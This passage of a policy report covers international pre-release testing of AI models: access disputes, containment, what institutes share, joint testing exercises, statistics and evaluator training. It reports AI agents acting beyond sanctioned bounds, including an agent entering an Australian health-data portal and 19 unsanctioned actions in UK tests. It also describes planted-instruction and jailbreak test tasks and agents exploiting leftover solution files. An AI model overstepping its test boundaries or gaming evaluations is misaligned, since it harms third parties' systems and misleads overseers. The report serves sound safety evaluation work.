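The institute had already missed one model by then, because Anthropic had not shared Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. Access had not stopped altogether, since de Zoete's letter also noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

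The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would again be able to test models before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute probably lost access to Anthropic's models for longer, given the case of Mythos 5.1. None of these accounts names a model that OpenAI withheld.

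The developers had reason to take a request seriously. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Anthropic had revoked access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models earlier in the year because of a directive from the US Commerce Department. OpenAI then agreed to a limited release of its next model, though its chief executive told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. By August the White House was deciding which organisations could join the two companies' early-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

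Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress the UK institute's reliance on developers' goodwill, but the episode suggests that it relies on the US government's goodwill too. Nobody broke a law or a treaty, so the UK had no one to appeal to and had to lobby. The institute regained access through the same sort of informal conversation. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long access would last, he replied that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

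The US government relies on voluntary agreements too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had updated terms by May 2026. But it can also pressure companies based in the United States in ways no foreign government can. A British law giving the institute a right to test would help with models on sale in Britain, though it would probably help much less with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

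The American argument for going first has some merit, because if a model can find weaknesses in US government systems, officials will want to repair them before more people get the model. A head start of fixed length would meet that need without an open-ended review. But even a fixed head start leaves other evaluators less time to test. If a developer makes a model available 20 business days before release and the US review takes 15, the UK institute has five left, about as many as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

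So the governments need an agreement with each other, in addition to the ones they have with developers. It should state who tests first, how long the first review can last, how much notice a government must give before suspending access, and whether the other institute can finish tests already running. Country B, which relies on A's results and has no access of its own, should also decide in advance what it will do if no result arrives.

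### Keeping the model inside the test

A model with hacking tools and a target may use the tools on something else. Containment means keeping the model's actions within the test environment, and it failed several times in 2026. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes a series of incidents in which AI systems gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and links them to the White House's concern about cybersecurity.

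In one of these incidents, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health data and accessed files. Mint describes an Australian government website as one of the systems that models targeted during testing. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September, about three months later. Business Standard calls it one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency without anyone directing it to.

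On 4 August the UK institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own tests, on tasks that involved finding security weaknesses. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These figures come from Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report on the White House request, which doesn't state how many of the 19 actions reached real systems. It also doesn't give the number of runs for each model, so Mythos 5's rate can't be compared with that of other models.

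If each unsanctioned action happened in a separate run, about 16% of the runs included one, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 23%. At that rate, A would have a 97% chance of at least one such action in its 20 runs of the office-network test. Even at a rate of 1%, A would have an 18% chance in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 290. A host country should therefore assume that models will sometimes try to act outside the test, and require barriers that stop them.

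The barriers are easier to design because the test uses two separate connections. The harness has to contact the developer's servers, where the model usually stays. The agent's commands run inside the copied network, which needs no outside connection. If evaluators keep the two connections apart, the agent can attack everything it can reach without affecting real systems.

From these cases, a host country could reasonably derive the following conditions:

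- The test environment has no route to the internet by default. Where a task needs one, evaluators list the permitted destinations and block everything else with equipment that the agent can't control.
- The environment contains no working passwords, real personal data or names and addresses that belong to real organisations.
- The evaluators and the developer sign a statement of what the agent may attack, and count anything outside it as an incident, even if it did no damage.
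- Someone watches the runs as they happen and has the authority to stop them without asking the developer.
- An independent team checks the barriers before the first run and after every change to the environment.
- The evaluators keep complete logs, and report any incident to the host government and to the owner of the affected system within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.
- The agreement names who pays for damage and which country's law applies.

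The reporting deadline matters because the owner of a system can't secure it or warn the people whose data it holds until they know about the breach. The US government's new AI task force declared on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. That duty doesn't necessarily cover a foreign institute testing an American model, so the agreement should state who reports in that case.

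A trial without incidents is weaker evidence than it may seem. If A completes 20 runs and the agent never acts outside the test, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 14%. A would need about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1%. This is another reason for people to check the barriers directly instead of inferring their strength from the model's good behaviour.

Isolation also makes a test less realistic. Real intruders look things up online, and a model may detect that a network with no outside connection is a test. Evaluators can restore some realism by putting copies of useful websites inside the environment. Where that isn't enough, B should accept a less realistic test and treat the score as a possible underestimate, because an outside connection would put other people's systems at risk.

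### What institutes can share with each other

After the test, A has methods, tasks, transcripts, results and whatever it learned about the developer's technology. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the two institutes nearest to the leading developers should give the rest of the Network. For any information that would be useful to share, the institute asks whether it is proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, it withholds the information from the Network, though it might still give it to a trusted ally. It decides everything else case by case.

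The first group, judged safe to share, includes evaluation standards, risk management standards, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. The middle group includes detailed evaluation methods, forecasts, early research and test results for models that are already public. The last group includes unreleased models, pre-release test results, detailed reports of security incidents at AI companies, and trade secrets such as model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

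Sharing information has practical benefits for the institute that provides it. Developers face fewer conflicting demands if institutes agree on methods, and other institutes can add to the work instead of duplicating it. Thurnherr also sees a danger in too little duplication, since institutes that all use one method will share its mistakes. Her main concerns are that companies may stop cooperating if an institute shares too much, and that every additional recipient could leak the information. If each of ten institutes had a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%.

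Under her proposal, A would withhold results from before release, but B needs to decide before the model goes on sale whether hospitals may use it. In the access agreement, A could ask for the developer's consent to send named institutes a one-page statement before release. The statement would give the score, its margin of error, the access level, the state of the safeguards and whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. Consent protects A's relationship with the developer, and a leak of the statement would do less damage than a leak of the full report.

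Incident reports need similar treatment. Thurnherr would keep detailed accounts of security incidents at AI companies away from the Network because they could reveal weaknesses, though she allows that institutes might share less detailed ones. After the Australian breach, it is hard to justify telling a country nothing when a model has entered its systems. The country needs to know what the agent reached and when, but not how the developer's own network is built.

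### Sharing between rivals

States that distrust each other can still share some information, though less than allies can. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the designs revealed little else. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this and other precedents to examine cooperation on AI. For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage.

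They judge two areas easier than the others. The first is shared protocols, which mostly record what all parties already know. The second is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The checks can be limited to agreed facts. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Both areas still carry risks, because states sometimes use standards negotiations to favour their own companies, and a rival could try to hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool.

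Shared infrastructure and evaluation work are harder. A jointly run computing cluster could serve harmful purposes as well as research. Evaluation software is less of a concern, and Bucknall and colleagues think that general platforms like Inspect probably expose nothing sensitive. The most sensitive part of evaluation may be elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in order to measure it. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. An elicitation technique that A discovers could likewise help a rival improve the performance of its own models.

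How much a joint test reveals also depends on its topic. Rivals can compare how often models produce false or biased content, or how they perform in different languages, without revealing much, but a joint test of cyberattacks could require each side to describe its own networks. Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of cooperation by these risks without weighing them against the benefits, so the safest areas may not be the most useful.

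The table below applies both studies to A's material. Neither study covers raw transcripts separately, so the row on transcripts extends their reasoning. The entries on sharing results with a rival also extend it.

| Material | With other members of the Network | With a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, scoring rules, reporting standards, general test software | Share by default | Share |
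| Detailed methods and elicitation techniques | Case by case | Withhold where they could improve a rival's models |
| Task sets | Case by case | Share only for non-sensitive topics |
| Raw transcripts | Case by case, after removing dangerous details | Withhold for cyber and biological tests |
| Results after release | Case by case, depending on the detail | Headline results |
| Results before release | Withhold, unless the developer consents to a short statement | Withhold |
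| Model weights, training data and other trade secrets | Withhold | Withhold |

A rival could still take part in useful work under these rules. China, which is outside the Network, could agree with its members on what counts as a successful break-in, how many attempts to allow and how to report uncertainty. Each side would test its own models with its own tasks. The scores wouldn't be directly comparable because the tasks would differ, but each side would know how the other had produced its scores. Each would have to trust that the other had reported its scores accurately, unless they also agreed on verification.

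### Openness and secrecy for biological and cyber tasks

The best argument for publishing tasks is that outsiders find mistakes. A's staff might never notice the password left in a readable folder, but a dozen other teams running the same test probably would. Publication also lets B check that the tasks measure what A claims, and makes it harder for a developer or government to report only the flattering runs. An institute that publishes nothing asks other governments to trust its competence and independence, which they may doubt.

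The case for secrecy is strongest when someone could learn from the test how to do harm. A good set of biological tasks identifies the steps that stop most people from making a weapon, and a transcript of a successful run may explain how to get past them. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed test records can contain information about specific pathogens and weak points in safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues add that anyone who wants to build a dangerous ability can use a numerical test of it to measure progress. A high score alone may draw attention to a route to a weapon that nobody had thought promising. Secrecy also helps keep the tasks out of models' training data.

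These arguments apply differently to cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, the owner of a system can often repair a weakness, and a task built around it is then much safer to publish. A and B could agree to release such tasks after a fixed delay, say a year after the repair. A task that describes a dangerous biological method may remain dangerous for decades because no similar repair is possible, so the default should be not to publish it. Tasks about general laboratory skills are less sensitive, and institutes can be more open with them.

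The Canadian institute's selective openness is a sensible starting point for both fields, but it keeps the tasks and transcripts secret, and many errors are found there. A reader of A's published method would learn that the agent had to retrieve a code from a server, but could not find out about the password.

B can check much of the secret part without keeping a copy of it. A can give every task a code number and release the outcome of each attempt under that number. B can then recalculate the margin of error and, if both countries used the same tasks, compare two models task by task without reading the tasks. A can also invite one of B's evaluators to read transcripts in a secure room. If one in ten of A's successes came from a fault in the test, an evaluator who read 30 randomly chosen successful runs would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one faulty run. B should choose the runs itself,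 and its evaluator must be skilled enough to recognise the fault.

Technical tools may eventually reduce the need for such visits. B could run its secret tasks on the developer's secret model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, without either side seeing the other's material. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of test environments that keep the test data private. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient with large models before anyone can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Until the tools improve, A and B's agreement will need to cover the visits, the security clearance B's evaluator needs and the notes the evaluator may take away.

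## Running the same test in several countries and comparing the results

Once institutes have a common protocol and access to a model, each can run the test and compare its score with the others'. The scores will rarely match exactly. Part of the difference is chance, because a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The rest, called a laboratory effect, comes from how each institute ran or scored the test. A government that relies on a foreign score needs to know how large this effect can be, since its own institute might have got a different score.

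Members of the Network ran joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and Singapore and South Korea published another study in June 2026. The 2024 pilot and the Singapore–Korea study are the most informative about laboratory effects because they compare different institutes' scores for the same model.

### The pilot of November 2024

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot shortly before the Network's first meeting. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. They expected it to score near the maximum on some benchmarks, but accepted this because the aim was to learn how to run a test together.

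The US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Each showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 96.4% in the US, 94.8% in the UK and 89.9% in Singapore. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the text. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction, so about six points of the original gap between the US and Singapore did not reflect the model's mathematical ability.

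On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The US had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 82.7. The UK and US published margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, which cover only random variation within each institute's set-up. Scores differed by up to 9.4 points between set-ups, so a government that received only one of these results would have thought it far more certain than it was.

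### The multilingual exercise of February 2025

The US institute had also tested Llama in 14 languages during the pilot, and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The next exercise focused on differences between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The complete set had 699 prompts per language, on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English.

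Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. An LLM judge scored the same answers and disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

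Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and annotators from the different institutes scored the answers. Having one institute run every test kept the set-up the same, which makes it easier to compare languages, but a gap between Japanese and Telugu could still come from the model, the translation or the strictness of the annotators. It also gives little information about how results vary between laboratories. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether the way they hosted the models affected the results. The main results come from a single run per language.

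The exercise also showed that an identical prompt can test different things in different countries. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would not have infringed copyright there.

In a separate cyber strand, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden code. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 800 runs, with ten attempts at each puzzle in English and ten in Korean. The UK also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, so they spent much less time reconciling results than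 they had in the pilot.

### The agentic exercise of July 2025

The third exercise tested agents and was the largest the members had run. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

The fraud and leakage strand used nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the total as about 1,500 tasks, counting each translation separately, though the full report's 156 tasks per language make 1,404. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. In a third kind, the request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

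*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often AI agents handled tasks safely in different languages. A larger closed-weight model handled 33% to 57% of tasks safely, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. A smaller open-weight model managed 14% to 35%, with an average of 23%. With 156 tasks, each run once, each figure has a margin of error of five to eight points, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance.

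The pass rates also reflect competence, not only safety. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for technical reasons, and those counted as failures too. In Farsi, by contrast, both models seemed better than in English at resisting planted instructions. The Canadian team concluded that this was probably because the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

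Two LLM judges scored the same runs and disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of them. In most languages, the judges were too lenient. For example, if an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators usually failed it for partly complying, but a judge might pass it because it hadn't finished the task.

In the cyber strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They began with the same settings of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Each institute then varied different settings.

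The choice of benchmark affected scores more than any setting. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect overall, partly because the agents worked around a missing tool. Without the tool for running Python programs, for instance, they ran Python from the command line.

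Higher temperatures lowered Model E's scores but not Model F's. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by 39%. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F was less sensitive because two other sampling settings already limited its randomness. Two institutes could therefore use the same temperature and still get different results if they left those other settings at different defaults. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both swap the two models, so a reader who relied on either would adjust the wrong model.

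Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and gains flattened out before 1 million. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but it spent most of those tokens repeating itself, and a bigger budget didn't help. Model F tended to give up long before the limit. UK AISI warns that more capable models may need larger budgets, and advises testing this on a comparable model first.

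A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's. Those faults didn't necessarily cause the failures, since other routes to the solution often remained open, but some clearly did. The instructions for one task said to use a file called encrypt.txt when the file was really encrypt.py, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents couldn't download a file that a person could open in a browser, and both models failed all ten attempts.

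The wrong filename would lower every institute's score, so comparing the scores would not reveal it. A blocked download, by contrast, might affect only one institute. Close agreement between institutes therefore shows that they ran the test in the same way, but the test itself may be faulty.

### The Singapore–Korea study of June 2026

Singapore and South Korea agreed on the tasks and scoring rules, then each built its own software and test environment. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. Nobody attacks the agent, but it can expose private data through carelessness. Each country's institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran three agents ten times on all 12.

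Both institutes used the same LLM judge and had a language model play the user, but other parts of the set-up differed. Singapore connected the agents to local or imitation services and stopped a run after 60 steps. Korea used Inspect and some live services, and stopped a run after 150 messages. The table shows how many runs were fully correct and fully safe.

| Tasks designed by | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
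|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Model A | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
| Singapore | Model B | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Singapore | Model C | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Korea | Model A | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| Korea | Model B | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Korea | Model C | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other, which is encouraging for two systems built separately. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. Nearly all its runs were safe in both countries, so the gap comes from correctness. The agent completed 35 runs without a mistake in Singapore and only 21 in Korea.

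Both institutes left out runs that the agent didn't finish within the limit. On Korea's tasks, this removed 17 of Singapore's runs and none of Korea's. If those 17 count as failures, Singapore's figures become 12, 20 and 10 out of 60, against Korea's 12, 19 and 11. These differ by at most one run each, so leaving out unfinished runs accounts for most of the gap on those tasks. A protocol could avoid this by counting unfinished runs as failures.

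Similar scores can also rest on different amounts of evidence. On Korea's tasks, Model C met 84.6% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 80.2% in Korea's. But Korea could not apply 19.1% of the criteria, compared with 2.5% for Singapore, because the agent in Korea's runs more often failed before it reached a step where it might have leaked anything. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting the share of criteria that could not be applied alongside the safety score.

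The LLM judge did much better here than in the 2025 exercise. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. About 8% of whole runs in Singapore's sample contained a disagreement, which is a fairer comparison with the earlier 23% and 28%. The tasks and models were different, but the criteria probably helped, because the judge had to answer narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), instead of deciding whether the agent had behaved safely.

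The simulated user was less reliable. In one run it invented a confirmation number and flight details for a booking the agent could not verify, and the agent carried on as if the booking were real. In about 5% of Singapore's runs it started acting as an assistant itself. Institutes that use a simulated user need to check its transcripts as well as the agent's.

### Models and dangers outside the exercises

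None of these exercises tested an unreleased frontier model, and none covered biological or chemical weapons. The cyber tasks came largely from public benchmarks. The institutes have therefore practised mostly on material they could share freely. This helped in the pilot, where they found the cause of the GSM8K gap by exchanging code and logs and reading transcripts together. The rules on sharing might prevent them from doing any of this with a secret biological test on an unreleased model.

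The US isn't listed as a participant in the agentic exercise, although the other institutes used the US centre's version of Cybench. The published exercises therefore give little evidence of how closely a recent American agent test would match a British one.

### Is the difference more than chance?

Suppose institutes X, Y and Z each run one model on the same 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each task. X reports a success rate of 30%, Y reports 34% and Z reports 42%. Each institute has 400 runs, but repeated attempts at one task can't replace attempts at new tasks.

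The within-task correlation measures how similar the results of repeated attempts at the same task are. At 0, knowing the task doesn't help predict the result. At 1, the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the overall success rate is about 35%. The model's chance of succeeding on its next attempt at a task is then about 68% after one success and about 18% after one failure.

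The variance of a single run is 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.228. With a correlation of 0.5, half of this variance (0.114) comes from differences between tasks and half from differences between attempts at the same task.

All three institutes used the same tasks, so a hard task lowers all their scores and largely cancels out when they compare them. Only the variation between attempts is left:

Standard error of the gap = √(2 × 0.114 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

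Chance alone would produce a gap larger than 4.7 points (1.96 times this standard error) only 5% of the time. The gaps of 12 points between X and Z and 8 points between Y and Z are far above that, so there is a laboratory effect. The 4-point gap between X and Y could be chance. Comparing three pairs makes a large gap by chance more likely, but a standard correction for this raises the threshold to only 5.7 points, which doesn't change these conclusions.

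A government usually also wants to know how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. Here the differences between tasks don't cancel, because another 40 tasks might be easier or harder:

Standard error for new tasks = √(0.114 ÷ 40 + 0.114 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

The margin is therefore about 11 points either way. So the institutes can be sure that X and Z ran the test differently but still be quite unsure how good the model is. The table compares these calculations with two common mistakes.

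| Calculation | 95% threshold or margin | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two institutes on the same tasks | 4.7 points | X and Z differ |
| Same gap, treating the tasks as two separate samples | 15.5 points | Hides the difference between X and Z |
| One institute's score, applied to new tasks | 11 points either way | X's 30% could mean anything from about 19% to 41% |
| Same score, treating all 400 runs as independent | 4.7 points either way | Makes the score look more than twice as precise as it is |

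The correlation will vary from test to test, and institutes can estimate it from their results on each task. With a correlation of 0.2, the threshold for a gap would be 5.9 points and the margin for new tasks would be 7.8 points. With a correlation of 0.8, they would be 3.0 and 13.4 points. The gap between X and Z is too large to be due to chance at any of these correlations.

The calculation also shows that extra attempts help more with comparing institutes than with measuring a model's ability. Using five attempts per task instead of ten would increase the margin for new tasks only from 11 to 11.5 points, but would raise the threshold for a gap between institutes from 4.7 to 6.6. This fits what Seah and colleagues found in the agentic exercise, where uncertainty stopped falling noticeably after about five attempts. Institutes that want to know how good a model is should therefore add tasks.

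The same method works for Singapore and Korea. With six tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, two institutes' scores for Model B would have to differ by about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance, or by about 17 after allowing for all six comparisons in the earlier table. The 23-point gap is a laboratory effect, and chance could easily explain the other five gaps.

### HiBayES

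These hand calculations work when every institute runs the same tasks the same number of times and nothing else varies. In the agentic exercise, however, institutes ran two models on two benchmarks with different temperatures, budgets, prompts and tools. They analysed the results with HiBayES, software from the UK institute that fits hierarchical statistical models. These models treat data as grouped in levels, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within benchmarks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

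For X, Y and Z, a simple version would be:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = overall level + task effect + institute effect

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a given task when a given institute runs the test. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which keeps p between 0 and 100% whatever effects the software adds. The software estimates all the effects at once and reports a range of plausible values for each. If the plausible values for the institute effects are clearly different, the institutes ran the test differently.

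The estimate for each task also draws on results from the other tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the model succeeds in all ten attempts at one task, its true success rate is probably a little below 100%, so the software moves the estimate slightly towards the average for the other tasks. The adjustment is larger when an estimate is based on few attempts. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this makes the method usable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where conventional tests become unreliable.

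The method gives probabilities, which help when a score is near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25% and ask whether 24.9% is really harmless and 25.1% really dangerous. X's 30% is above that threshold, but with the margin for new tasks, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is only about 82%. For Z's 42%, it is over 99%. (Both figures use a simple approximation and assume no prior opinion about the model.)

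They also leave out the laboratory effect. The three scores suggest that institutes typically differ from their average by about 6 points, and including this variation would lower X's 82% to about 73%. But three institutes are too few to estimate the spread well, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 38 points. An analyst using HiBayES would have to choose a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data, and with so few institutes the result would depend heavily on that choice. Participants should therefore agree on the prior before they run the test.

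Some evidence suggests that the extra complexity is worthwhile. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those ignoring the grouping of the data can report false differences between models. On agent tests, the hierarchical method gave the most stable estimates as the amount of data changed. The study builds its statistical models into the HiBayES package, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The developers of evalstats, another statistics tool, chose conventional methods for now, though *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls a Bayesian version an exciting direction. It also says people might ignore the uncertainty even if the statistics were right.

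The HiBayES analysis in the agentic exercise wasn't designed to detect laboratory effects. Seah and colleagues list terms for the task, benchmark, model, token budget, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute. Because each institute varied different settings, the effect of a setting could be confused with the effect of the institute that tested it. A future exercise could avoid this if every institute ran the common settings in full and the analysis included an institute term.

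### Where to look for the cause

The 12-point gap between X and Z amounts to 48 runs out of 400, so the institutes should first check which tasks those runs come from. If Z got about one extra success on most tasks, the likely cause is something general, such as a prompt or a sampling setting. If five tasks account for nearly all of the gap, with Z succeeding almost every time and X never, probably either X's environment is broken for those tasks or Z's contains a shortcut.

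Next, the institutes can score each other's transcripts, which costs little because nobody has to run the model again. If Z's scoring software gives X's transcripts 41%, the scoring is responsible for nearly all the difference. If it still gives them 30%, the cause lies in how the two institutes ran the model. They can then work through the following, roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

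- Which runs count. One institute may drop runs that hit a limit or crashed, while the other counts them as failures. Even a shared rule can distort the comparison if one institute's runs hit the limit more often, as Singapore's did on Korea's tasks.
- How the software reads answers. A correct answer in an unexpected format may count as wrong, which was part of the problem in the pilot.
- The judges. Two LLM judges, or two groups of annotators, may treat partial success differently.
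- Limits on tokens, steps, messages and time. A limit of 60 steps isn't equivalent to one of 150 messages, because a single step can involve several messages.
- The model's version, host and sampling settings, including those that neither institute chose deliberately.
- The environment. Files may be missing, or one institute may block a download that the other allows.
- Prompts, tools and the harness, including whatever one institute improved during tuning.
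- Successes that shouldn't count, such as a code that the agent found in a leftover solution file.

If reading and rescoring don't explain the gap, X can adopt Z's settings one at a time and rerun the test. A rerun of 400 attempts can easily show an effect of 12 points, but it might miss smaller ones. If three differences contribute four points each, the institutes would need about 28 attempts per task to have an 80% chance of detecting any one of them. It may be quicker for X to adopt all of Z's settings at once, confirm that the gap disappears, and then restore its own settings in groups.

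The two institutes should be careful about rerunning only the tasks where their results differ most. Some of those differences were large by chance and will shrink on a second run even if nobody has fixed anything. Both institutes should rerun the selected tasks, so that chance affects them equally.

Until the institutes find the cause, they should publish all three scores with their settings rather than an average of 35%. If X's environment was broken, Z's 42% is the better estimate of what the model can do. If Z's agent was reading leftover solution files, the better estimate is probably in the low thirties, where X and Y roughly agree.

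## Training evaluators and auditors and checking their competence

Finding the cause of a 12-point gap between two institutes' results requires reading transcripts, repairing test environments and doing the statistics, and few people can do this well. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of leading AI developers. The two groups often share social circles and views about AI risk, so they may also share blind spots. A government that wants to run its own tests, or to judge another country's, has to train more people and then check that they can do the work.

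### The roles in an evaluation team

The table shows who would work on the office-network test and what each person must be able to do.

| Role | Work on the office-network test | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | Builds the copied network and runs the model in it | Find faults such as a readable password before the first run, bring out the model's full ability, and keep the agent away from real systems |
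| Statistician | Decides how many networks and attempts the test needs, and calculates the margin of error | Separate chance from laboratory effects, and recognise when the data are too thin for a conclusion |
| Domain expert (here a professional security tester) | Chooses tasks that match the route to harm, and judges partial successes | Explain what a score means for a real attack and which obstacles the test leaves out |
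| Transcript reviewer | Reads what the agent did, and checks any software that searches the transcripts | Recognise cheating, refusals and broken tools, and apply written definitions consistently |
| Report writer | Explains the result to ministers and other institutes | State the conditions and uncertainty so that a non-specialist understands them, and remove dangerous details without misleading anyone |
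| Auditor | Checks the finished evaluation against a standard, from outside the team | Trace each claim back to the logs, and refuse to approve a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support |

In a small institute one person may fill several of these roles, but some combinations are risky. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where expertise and good intentions have not protected examiners from bias. An engineer who built the copied network shouldn't be the only person looking for faults in it. The auditor should have taken no part in the test. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar anyone who owns shares in the tested company, or whose immediate family does.

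The auditor's role is the least settled. In aerospace, outside auditors working under US aviation certification must complete training in a specific quality standard. By contrast, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems, found that the audits involved more than ten distinct roles and that their criteria varied widely. About two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so few people can have learned the job by doing it.

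### Courses and on-the-job training

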